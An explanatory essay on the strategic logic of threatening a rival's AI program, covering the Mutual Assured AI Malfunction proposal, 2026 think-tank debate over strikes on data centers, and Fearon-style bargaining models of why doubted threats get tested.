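# Why a rival would test a doubted threat to strike its AI program

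## What it means to threaten a rival's AI program

Some strategists expect advanced AI to matter so much to national power that states will threaten to attack each other's AI programs. A state would announce or imply that it will disable a rival's computers if the rival's AI work goes beyond some point. The threat works only if the rival believes it. A rival that suspects a bluff has a reason to carry on and see what happens. Bargaining theory, the study of how parties with conflicting interests reach a deal or fail to, suggests that carrying on can be the sensible choice even when it risks a war that neither side wants.

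Suppose one country warns another that it will disable the other's data centers if AI research there becomes fully automated. Data centers are the warehouse-sized buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI systems. In fully automated research, AI systems would propose, run and judge the experiments that lead to better AI systems, without human researchers. The second country's leading laboratory is perhaps a year away from that. The second country's government knows that the first country has missiles and hackers, but doubts that the first country would use them against a nuclear-armed power over laboratory research. It can halt the work and give up whatever automated research would have brought, or it can let the work continue and find out whether the first country will carry out its threat.

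The threatening state is the country that gives the warning, and the target state is the country that must decide whether to stop. The threatening state's red line is the point beyond which it says it will attack. The target state can count missiles from satellite photographs, but it cannot observe the threatening state's resolve, which is how far that state would go and what losses it would accept rather than give way. A country can have overwhelming military power but very little resolve over a particular matter. The target state tests the threat when it goes ahead anyway, partly to find out whether the threatening state will attack.

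Strategists distinguish deterrence, which is meant to keep a rival from starting something, from compellence, which is meant to make a rival do something, such as stop or undo what it has already begun. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the term compellence in the 1960s, thought it was usually harder than deterrence, because a state that gives in to compellence has to change course visibly, while a state that gives in to deterrence does nothing and can claim it never meant to act. A threat against an AI program has elements of both. It is formally deterrence, since the threatening state asks only that its rival not cross a line. But the laboratory is already working toward that line, with staff, chips and money committed, so an instruction to stay short of it would feel much like an order to stop to the people working there.

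The timing of the attack also matters. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes first because it believes its enemy is about to attack. A preventive attack comes earlier, when the rival has made no threat to attack but is growing stronger, and the attacker wants to stop that while it still can. Bombing a data center because of what researchers might soon build in it would be preventive. The attacker would be acting on a forecast, and the target state could fairly answer that it had attacked nobody.

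The forecast usually concerns either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds humans. Neither has an agreed measurement, so two governments could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, is the best-known attempt to build a strategy on threats of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, if any state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter states from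 trying. They present MAIM partly as a policy to adopt and partly as a description of how things already are, because they argue that sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy and the major powers are all exposed to it.

A government has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it might gain weapons, or defenses against other countries' weapons, that leave everyone else at its mercy. If the rival loses control, the system itself endangers every country, including those that had no part in building it. Reassurance about one outcome does not remove the fear of the other. Even if the rival proves that it can control its AI, other governments still have reason to fear how the rival will use it.

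Automated research makes the fear urgent. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs entirely without people, with each generation of systems developing the next. If that made progress ten times faster, a decade's worth of progress would take one year. A rival that starts a few months behind could be many years behind, at today's pace, by the time its spies report back. The imagined threat at the beginning of this section therefore concerns automated research rather than superintelligence itself, because a state that waits for superintelligence may be too late to do anything about it.

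The strength of this argument depends on how directly AI turns into power, which is disputed. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that had it would still need to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that might not work. If Stokes is right, a government has less to fear from coming second, and less reason to risk a war to avoid it. Both positions concern a technology that nobody has yet seen in operation. For the threat, it matters which position the threatening state's leaders believe, and the target state can only guess at that.

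Under MAIM, a state can act against a rival's AI program without using missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible actions that begins with espionage, which a state needs anyway to know what its rival is doing. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider might tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs worse than its developers expected. Open cyberattacks are a step above that, for instance on a data center's cooling or on the power plants that supply it. These are followed by physical strikes on the data centers, and then by wider conflict, with threats against targets unrelated to AI.

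The rungs of the escalation ladder differ in how clearly they show resolve, as well as in how violent they are. If hackers sabotage a training run, the engineers may blame their own code, in which case the project is delayed but the target state learns nothing about anyone's resolve. A missile strike is clearly an attack, but it kills people on the target state's territory and invites retaliation. A state could therefore be willing to act on the lower rungs but not the higher ones. The threat's credibility is a separate question for each rung, and a target state could believe the threat of hacking while dismissing the threat of missiles.

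The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. In both cases, each side is supposed to hold back because it knows that both are vulnerable. But under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which is nearly impossible to mistake, and by then it has already suffered the catastrophe it was trying to prevent. Under MAIM, the threatening state has to judge how far a rival's research program has advanced, and it is unclear exactly where the line would lie. It also has to attack first, while its own cities are intact and could be lost in what follows. This is one reason critics have doubted that the threat is credible. MAD also remains in force alongside MAIM, so a state that threatens a nuclear-armed rival must consider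 the risk of nuclear retaliation before it attacks.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No government appears to have publicly threatened to attack a rival's AI program in order to stop its research. The closest case so far is from March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli military campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard followed it with a target list naming dozens of facilities that belong to Microsoft, Google and other American firms. The strikes show that a state at war will attack data centers. They are much weaker evidence about whether a state at peace would do so over a research result, because Iran set no condition about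 AI research, and American companies could not have removed themselves from the list by slowing their work.

The public discussion of intervening against a rival's AGI has come from think tanks. Stokes's report for CNAS, published on August 27, 2026, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others are to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, with AGI on the agenda.

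Press accounts went much further than the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described it as a call for readiness drills up to and including military strikes on Chinese data centers. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, presented this as a proposal to strike. None of the report's nine recommendations calls for a strike, and its executive summary does not mention one. The passage on sabotage that Wilkins quotes concerns a "laggard state" that might target the leading state's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes adds there that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

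Stokes did discuss strikes, though, at an online event in early September. According to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures. The options under discussion ranged from diplomacy through espionage and cyber operations to physical attacks on the data centers that train and run Chinese AGI, and he acknowledged that such attacks could lead to full-scale war between the two countries. He was proposing to study strikes, which is weaker than recommending them and much weaker than threatening them, something only a government could do. Even a hostile Chinese-language commentary from 华侨网, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), concedes that a think tank's report is not a decision of the American government.

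Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* who holds no government post, paid less attention to the distinction. He wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war. According to 愛傳媒, he wanted the response to target American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and sites in the United States itself. He said the purpose was to prevent a war by convincing the other side that it would suffer badly if it attacked. Within about ten days of the report's publication, an analyst on one side had raised the possibility of a threat and Hu had answered with a counter-threat, though neither had the authority to carry one out.

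*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a rough precedent for the exercise that Stokes recommends, a series of exercises at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government. Participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that also marks a step toward a future transformed by AI, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through its implications. Exercises like these can show what people consider when given a scenario, but a president with real missiles may or may not be more cautious than the participants.

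Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and they instructed their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. At a second summit in Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November, and on a separate channel for handling AI incidents. The White House calls the regular dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence in the sense defined above. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and that the summit produced no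 major breakthroughs. Such a channel would let one government warn the other in private, but it cannot make the warning believable.

### Either country could be the target

The United States currently fits the role of target state at least as well as China does, though most of the American discussion gives that role to China. 华侨网 relays an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American developers lead China by some months in the most advanced models, and CNAS finds that China's AI community is not guided by the aim of AGI the way Silicon Valley is, "at least not yet". If an American laboratory is likely to reach fully automated research first, Beijing would be the one trying to prevent it, and Washington would have to decide whether Beijing's threat was serious. The roles could still be reversed, since Stokes allows for a surprise Chinese breakthrough.

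American data centers are plausible targets, too. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes them as "increasingly lucrative targets" for espionage, cyberattack, sabotage and physical attack. The report covers more than a race to AGI. More than half of federal agencies are adopting AI systems that act without a human operator, and similar systems manage tasks in transportation, telecommunications and banking, so a data center outage can shut down vital services. A state that meant to strike only a research project might therefore do much wider damage than it intended, and the target state might not believe that this was an accident.

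*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models sabotage by both countries, beginning with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. In this game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In Root's version, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium, the outcome when each side plays its best strategy, is mutual sabotage. This result depends on the payoffs Root assigns, and real governments may value the outcomes differently. A single round also leaves no room for a warning, because both sides choose at once and neither can make a threat and wait for the other's response.

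The harder case is when there is time for a warning but the government that receives it does not believe it. When would that government be better off continuing its AI program to find out whether the threat is real? How could this lead to a war that neither side would have chosen had it known the other's resolve? What could either side do beforehand to prevent that war?

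## Why the threat is doubted and why words do not settle it

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a threat against an AI program deters nobody unless the target state's leaders believe they face a substantial risk of sabotage or escalation. They have plenty of reasons to doubt it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney set out many of them in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which imagines that the United States leads in AI and China makes the threat. Most of what they write would also hold with the countries swapped. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, answered them and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), written with Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety.

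### Whether a strike would be worth its cost

The threatening state would be attacking a country that can retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Washington meant it, China could risk nuclear war just by hacking an American AI project, and a missile strike would be riskier still. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination.

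Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because the threatening state only has to stop a project, and covert sabotage can do that even if nobody learns who was responsible. They too cite American policy on cyberattacks, but as evidence that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This is decent evidence, but it is awkward for MAIM, because the same threat might deter an attack on the power plants that supply a data center, which is a step on MAIM's own escalation ladder.

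Nuclear weapons do not rule out conventional attacks. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls this a rare instance of conventional conflict among nuclear powers. The fighting lasted days and stayed conventional. But India said it was responding to a terrorist attack that had already killed its citizens. A government that bombed a laboratory because of a forecast would find the attack harder to justify, both at home and abroad.

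The strike might also fail, or buy only a little time. The target state could rebuild its data centers, move the training run elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, says the threat's credibility is questionable chiefly because sabotage may not prevent a rival's progress. The attacker also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's AI progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proposers acknowledge.

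Hendrycks and Khoja think AI programs are very exposed for now. The most advanced systems need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily bury them. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would rather spend on getting ahead.

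Proponents of MAIM compare it with America's continuing efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but the comparison gives their case only limited support. It shows that states will use force against a dangerous technology before it is finished. But Perry World House reported in November 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to coerce Tehran into negotiating the program away, had not succeeded so far. Iran has no nuclear weapons and is far weaker than the United States or China.

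The threatening state may need only a delay. If it is six months behind, six months of disruption could close the gap. Delaney also suggests, in a later essay, that saboteurs could hide malicious code in a rival's training run, or just announce that they had. The rival might then be unable to trust its own AI for military work, even if none of its buildings were damaged.

Bombing a civilian data center is also far outside accepted conduct. Governments regard training an AI system as normal and legitimate, and MAIM would work only if they came to regard some training runs as close to an act of war. In 2026, when Jacob Stokes of CNAS raised the possibility of strikes, the German technology site WinFuture called it a "crazy proposal" (*Irrer Vorschlag*) in its headline. A headline is thin evidence about what governments would do, but it suggests how people might react if a government made the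 threat itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt to strategic realities, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is fair, but the adaptation took decades and came after the weapons had been used. A government that learns its rival is a year from automated research would have to change its view of acceptable conduct within that year. The change would be smaller for hacking, which states already do to each other routinely, or if a war had already begun for some other reason, as it had when Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centers. A missile threat made during a war over Taiwan would therefore be easier to believe than the same threat made in peacetime.

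### Whether a rival's AGI is worth fighting over

A government would run these risks only if it expected letting the rival go ahead to be worse. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would be sure enough of this. It might turn out that no country ever gains a large lead, the laggard may steal the leader's models, and nuclear weapons may continue to protect the countries that have them. The most developed argument about nuclear weapons is James Fearon's essay "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon is a political scientist at Stanford, and the second half of this section is based on his much older work on bargaining.

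Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons can protect a weak country. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been close to helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. Now its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and America's enormous advantage in warheads has not let Washington coerce it into giving them up. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares nuclear crises to an auction, in which the sides bid by accepting more and more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent. An economy enlarged by AGI would therefore help much less in a nuclear crisis than in a conflict without nuclear weapons.

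A state with AGI could escape this condition only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defense, and Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, against an enemy that could add decoys and move its forces at random. Even against a perfect missile shield, the enemy could smuggle bombs into cities or send them by undersea drone. Fearon grants that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that the resulting arms race would be dangerous in itself. But he considers a decisive military leap "not likely enough to warrant intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks".

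If the threatening state's leaders agree with him, their threat is probably a bluff. Even if they lost the race to AGI, their missiles would let them refuse a rival's demands on anything vital.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that alone possessed superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, and that its main advantage would be the speed at which it could develop and field one breakthrough after another. Fearon answers that factories, armies and bureaucracies would slow down even a brilliant design. No experiment can settle this today. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, treat AI's effect on nuclear deterrence as an open question that may determine the stakes of the whole race. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the political scientist Erica Lonergan is more dismissive. She sees "a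 great deal of hype" about AI transforming deterrence and gives the MAIM paper as an example.

Fearon's argument does not cover AI systems that themselves threaten security, and he says he has no considered view on them. This gap matters because a government that expects its rival to lose control of a superintelligence has a reason to strike whether or not its own submarines are safe.

The beliefs of the threatening state's leaders may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point in the same volume as Fearon, noting that a leader who wrongly fears that a rival is about to neutralize his nuclear forces may attack anyway. Mueller also gives reasons why Beijing might not want to attack. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the result and put it to better use, which would make wrecking the American laboratories counterproductive.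 It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. An American president deciding whether to believe a Chinese threat would have to guess which of these views Beijing's leaders hold.

### One analyst's estimate

Delaney has put numbers on the question. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divides MAIM into three claims, again with China making the threat. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

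| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these together gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more. This is one analyst's judgment, and the multiplication is rough, because Delaney treats the claims as largely independent but observes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to escalate. The second claim already includes a six-month delay, so the 25 percent is the chance that China's action works and Washington then gives way.

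The probabilities in the first two rows matter most to a target state, and they multiply to 42 percent. A president who accepted Delaney's figures would think an effective Chinese attack was a little less likely than not, but much too likely to ignore. Delaney warns that Washington might underestimate the chance, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and the Americans could mistake a serious threat for another of those.

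### Why there should be a deal

Asking the rival what it would really do tends not to work for the target state, and Fearon (1995) explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. His formal argument covers rational governments in any dispute. He first shows that they should always have something to agree on.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it and bears war costs of 15, win or lose. War is therefore worth 35 to each (50 minus 15), and neither should accept less in a negotiation. Any split that gives each side more than 35 is better for both than fighting, so the bargaining range runs from a 35–65 split to a 65–35 split. It is 30 points wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. If war cost each side 20, the range would run from 30–70 to 70–30.

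Let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the chance that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both do better than war if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Such a share exists as long as war has any cost. This holds even when one side is much stronger, because greater strength shifts the range in that side's favor without closing it.

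Fearon measures the costs relative to how much a state values the prize, so low costs mean high resolve. A state that cares intensely about the dispute has low costs in this sense, even if it expects terrible casualties.

The argument requires that the states can divide the prize, and a lead in AI may not be divisible. Fearon doubts that many disputes are all-or-nothing, since governments can link one issue to another or pay each other. In the AI case, they could bargain over how much computing power a program may use, how far it may automate its research, or who shares in the results. But if even a small lead would grow into dominance, a compromise that left one side slightly ahead might be no better for the other side than defeat.

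Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why states fight even when they have a bargaining range. One is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later. The other is that states have private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

Private information can hide the bargaining range in two ways. The states may disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each values war at 85, and no division of 100 can give both 85. Fearon argues that rational governments with the same facts should arrive at the same odds, so such a disagreement means at least one knows something the other does not. Or they may agree about the odds, but one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. In either case they could avoid a war by telling each other what they know.

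### Why asking does not work

In the second case, the target state decides how far to take its AI program, and the threatening state then decides whether to tolerate it or fight. Both agree that a war would be an even contest. The threatening state may be resolved, with war costs of 15, or unresolved, with costs of 40. A resolved state will fight if the target leaves it with less than 35, while an unresolved state will tolerate anything above 10.

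The target does not know which kind of state it faces. If it did, it would push exactly as far as it safely could, and there would be no war. If it leaves its rival 35, it avoids war but may give away 25 points to a bluffer. If it leaves the rival 10, it gains those 25 points if the rival is unresolved, but gets a war if the rival is resolved. Fearon shows that under broad conditions, a state in this position does best to accept some chance of war, provided its own costs of fighting are not too large.

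Suppose the threatening state can make an announcement before the target decides how far to push. A resolved state will truthfully say, "We will fight for anything less than 35." An unresolved state will say the same thing, because if the target believes the threat, the state gets 35 instead of 10. The target therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves more generally that if a state loses nothing by making an announcement, a target that does not choose at random among its options will push equally far whatever it hears, and the risk of war will be the same as if nobody had spoken. Economists call such announcements cheap talk.

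Even if the threatening state is honest, its rival will discount the warning, because a state that was bluffing would give the same one.

Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning sounded like the bluff Berlin expected. When the German ambassador in London reported on July 26 that Britain might also fight, the German chancellor worried that France and Britain might promise Russia their support while thinking German mobilization was a bluff, and respond with a bluff of their own. Historians still argue about how much Germany wanted the war, so the case is a good illustration of Fearon's mechanism but weaker evidence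 that the mechanism caused the war.

### When a serious state keeps quiet

States may exaggerate their strength, but a state that is strong and fully prepared to fight sometimes has good reason to hide it. A target therefore cannot reliably treat silence as a sign of weakness.

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have settled if Russia had been willing to. But Japan could not correct Russia's overconfidence. Russian leaders would not have believed a mere claim that the Japanese army was good, and backing up the claim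 by explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

A state that threatens a rival's AI program could easily be in Japan's position. Suppose its hackers already have access to the systems that cool the rival's largest data center. It could prove this by describing the access in detail, but the rival's engineers would then quickly cut it off. If it says only that it has "options", it sounds the same as a state that has none. Missile threats have the same problem, since a rival that learned which of its sites had been located could move or protect them.

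A state may also hide its resolve to avoid looking like the aggressor. In 1914 the German chancellor concealed how firmly he supported Austria's plans because he needed the backing of Germany's Social Democrats and hoped to keep British opinion from turning against him. For the same reason, he avoided asking London directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, when Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down. A government privately ready to bomb a rival's laboratories would have similar worries about its voters and allies.

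### When talk does inform

The result about cheap talk depends on the speaker always wanting the listener to believe that the speaker will fight. Otherwise, words can carry information. Fearon notes work in economics in which cheap talk can credibly show that someone is willing to negotiate seriously, because a person with no interest in a deal gains little by pretending. Private channels are useful for this and for explaining what a threat covers. If the target state does not know whether its rival objects to all large training runs or only to fully automated research, both can gain by clearing that up. The threatening state will still be tempted, though, to draw its line earlier than the point at which it would act.

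Words help only partly with accidents. American and Chinese security experts whose dialogue feeds into official talks have urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a cyber operation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). One government might then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Both sides want to avoid a war by mistake, so they have good reason to agree in advance on whom to call and what to check. During an incident, however, a government's claim that it was an accident would prove little, because a government that had attacked would say the same thing.

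Fearon allows that reputation may also give words more weight when the same states meet repeatedly in sufficiently similar disputes, because a state caught bluffing in one is less likely to be believed in the next. So far there are no earlier threats of this kind over AI, so the target has to judge from other kinds of dispute, and China's record of final warnings does little to make a Chinese threat believable. Fearon's result also changes if a state has to give something up to make the announcement, which is the idea behind costly signals.

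### Whether better negotiations could prevent the war

Fearon's proof covers one sequence of moves, so it leaves open whether a mediator, several rounds of offers or a cleverer procedure could reveal the truth without a fight. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2011) addresses all such procedures at once.

Fey and Ramsay use a theorem called the revelation principle. In theory, any negotiation can be replaced by a neutral referee to whom each state privately reports its resolve or strength, and who then announces the outcome the negotiation would have produced. If each state's strategy in the negotiation was the best available to it, each does best by reporting honestly to the referee. So if no scheme of honest reports can always avoid war, no negotiation can. Fey and Ramsay add the condition, taken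 from international politics, that nobody can force a state to accept a deal it likes less than fighting.

They find that what the states are unsure about matters a great deal. Suppose first that the states agree on each side's odds of winning but do not know each other's costs of war, or resolve. Then there is a procedure that always keeps the peace. In the example with even odds, a mediator could propose a 50–50 split. War is worth less than 50 to both states however resolved they are, so both accept.

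But Fey and Ramsay also prove that under every procedure that always keeps the peace, as under this one, a state can expect the same terms whether it is resolved or not. If resolved states got better terms, unresolved states would imitate them, since there would be no risk of war to deter them. So a threatening state need not prove its resolve if it would accept terms based on facts everyone can observe, but it can get better terms for being unusually determined only in a negotiation that might end in war.

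Doubt about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each of them 15, and each knows its own military ability but not its rival's. If the strongest version of each state expects to win 70 percent of the time, that version values war at 55. A peaceful deal must offer it at least 55, and must offer weaker versions the same, or they would pretend to be strong. The two states together would need 110, so no procedure can guarantee peace. If war cost each side 20, each would need only 50, and a peaceful procedure would exist again. An outsider could also close the gap by adding 10 to the prize, though Fey and Ramsay warn that when war costs are low, the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole prize.

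A rival may doubt the threatening state's resolve, meaning its willingness to risk retaliation, break with accepted conduct and fight over AGI at all. It may also doubt the state's strength, meaning its ability to make the attack work. If an attack would probably lead to nuclear war, the destruction would be so great that some peaceful procedure should exist for settling either kind of doubt, although the two governments would still have to find it and agree to use it. Covert sabotage is far less destructive, and it is also where each side knows least about what the other can do. The attacker knows which systems its hackers have entered and the defender knows which of its defenses are real, but neither can show the other without losing its advantage.

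## When testing the threat is worth the risk

In the simplest case, the target state can either stop its AI program or press on and leave the threatening state to decide whether to strike. Stopping counts as 0. If the target state presses on, it gains *G* if no strike comes and loses *L* if one does. Its leaders put the chance of a strike at *q*.

On average, pressing on is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, which is better than stopping as long as *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 60 and *L* is 40, the cutoff is 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured what a lead in AI is worth. In this example, leaders who thought a strike more likely than not, at 55 percent, would still press on, because their expected gain of 27 would exceed their expected loss of 22.

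How believable a threat has to be depends on how much the strike would hurt. If hackers would spoil only a few weeks of work, *L* might be 5, and the target state would continue its program unless it thought the attack more than 92 percent likely. If a strike would probably lead to nuclear war, *L* might be 6,000, and a 1 percent chance of a strike would be enough to make the state stop.

But the worst threats are the hardest to believe. Delaney lists China's possible attacks, from hacking to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and thinks the most severe are much less likely. The target state has to weigh them all at once. Suppose it expects a 50 percent chance of losing 10 to a cyberattack, a 5 percent chance of losing 200 to a missile strike, and a 45 percent chance of gaining 60 because neither happens. Continuing its AI program is then worth 12 on average (27 − 5 − 10). If the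 chance of a missile strike is 10 percent, continuing is worth −1, and the target state should stop. Even leaders who are sure of the chance of a cyberattack would have to decide whether the chance of a missile strike is 5 or 10 percent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

Delaney's figures imply a 42 percent chance that China would attack effectively. American leaders who accepted that number should stop only if they expected the harm from an attack to be at least 1.4 times or so what they would gain by going unpunished. They might well disagree about the gain. Delaney thinks a decisive lead over China is not a key priority for the American public, and that Washington could achieve most of its aims if both countries survived as major powers. The target state's response to an attack also matters. Delaney suggests that if Washington expects China to attack, and expects to back down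 once it does, it may do best not to race visibly in the first place.

### How far to push

The target state can also run a smaller program. Let *x* be the fraction of the full program it carries out, from 0 (stopping) to 1 (the full program). It gains 60*x* if no strike comes and loses 40, regardless of *x*, if one does.

The threatening state would lose 50*x* by letting the program continue, and it strikes if it would lose less by striking. It knows its own loss from striking, which is low if it is highly resolved. The target state knows only that this loss is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. At half the full program (*x* = 0.5), the threatening state would lose 25 by letting the program continue, so there is a 25 percent chance that it would lose less by striking. In general, the chance of a strike is 0.5*x*. The target state's expected payoff is therefore (1 − 0.5*x*)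 × 60*x* − 0.5*x* × 40, which simplifies to 40*x* − 30*x*².

| Share of the full program | Gain if no strike comes | Chance of a strike | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 17% | 10 |
| 2/3 | 40 | 33% | 13.3 |
| 1 | 60 | 50% | 10 |

The rival's best choice is two-thirds of the full program, which carries a one-in-three chance of a strike. Expanding the program up to that point adds more to the expected gain than to the expected loss, but expanding it further adds more to the loss.

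If the target state knew how much its rival would lose by striking, it would stop just short of provoking a strike. Against a rival that would lose 20, it would run 40 percent of the program, which also harms the rival by 20, and gain 24. Because it does not know, it runs two-thirds of the program. That harms this rival by 33, so the rival strikes and the target state loses 40.

Averaged over all possible threatening states, the target state would gain 45 if it knew the threatening state's cost of striking, compared with 13.3 when it has to guess. The threatening state has no such reason to want its cost known. If its cost is 20, it ends up 20 worse off whether the target state knows this, in which case it tolerates the program, or has to guess, in which case it strikes. If its cost is 80, it prefers to keep the target state guessing, because a target state that knew would run the full program.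 This is one more reason to expect the doubt to last, although the result depends on the order of moves, which lets the target state take everything short of a strike.

The target state faces the same choice in Fearon's bargaining model, which he describes in terms of a land grab: "The larger the grab, the greater the risk of war". The political scientist Robert Powell named this the risk-return tradeoff in 1999. As Powell (2006) describes it, a state that offers more is more likely to avoid war but keeps less for itself.

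In the illustration, the target state judges the odds correctly, accepts a one-in-three risk because the gamble is worth it, and sometimes loses. Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?*, a short teaching page, attributes such wars to "overly-optimistic states" that demand too much. Such optimism would increase the danger, but the illustration does not depend on it.

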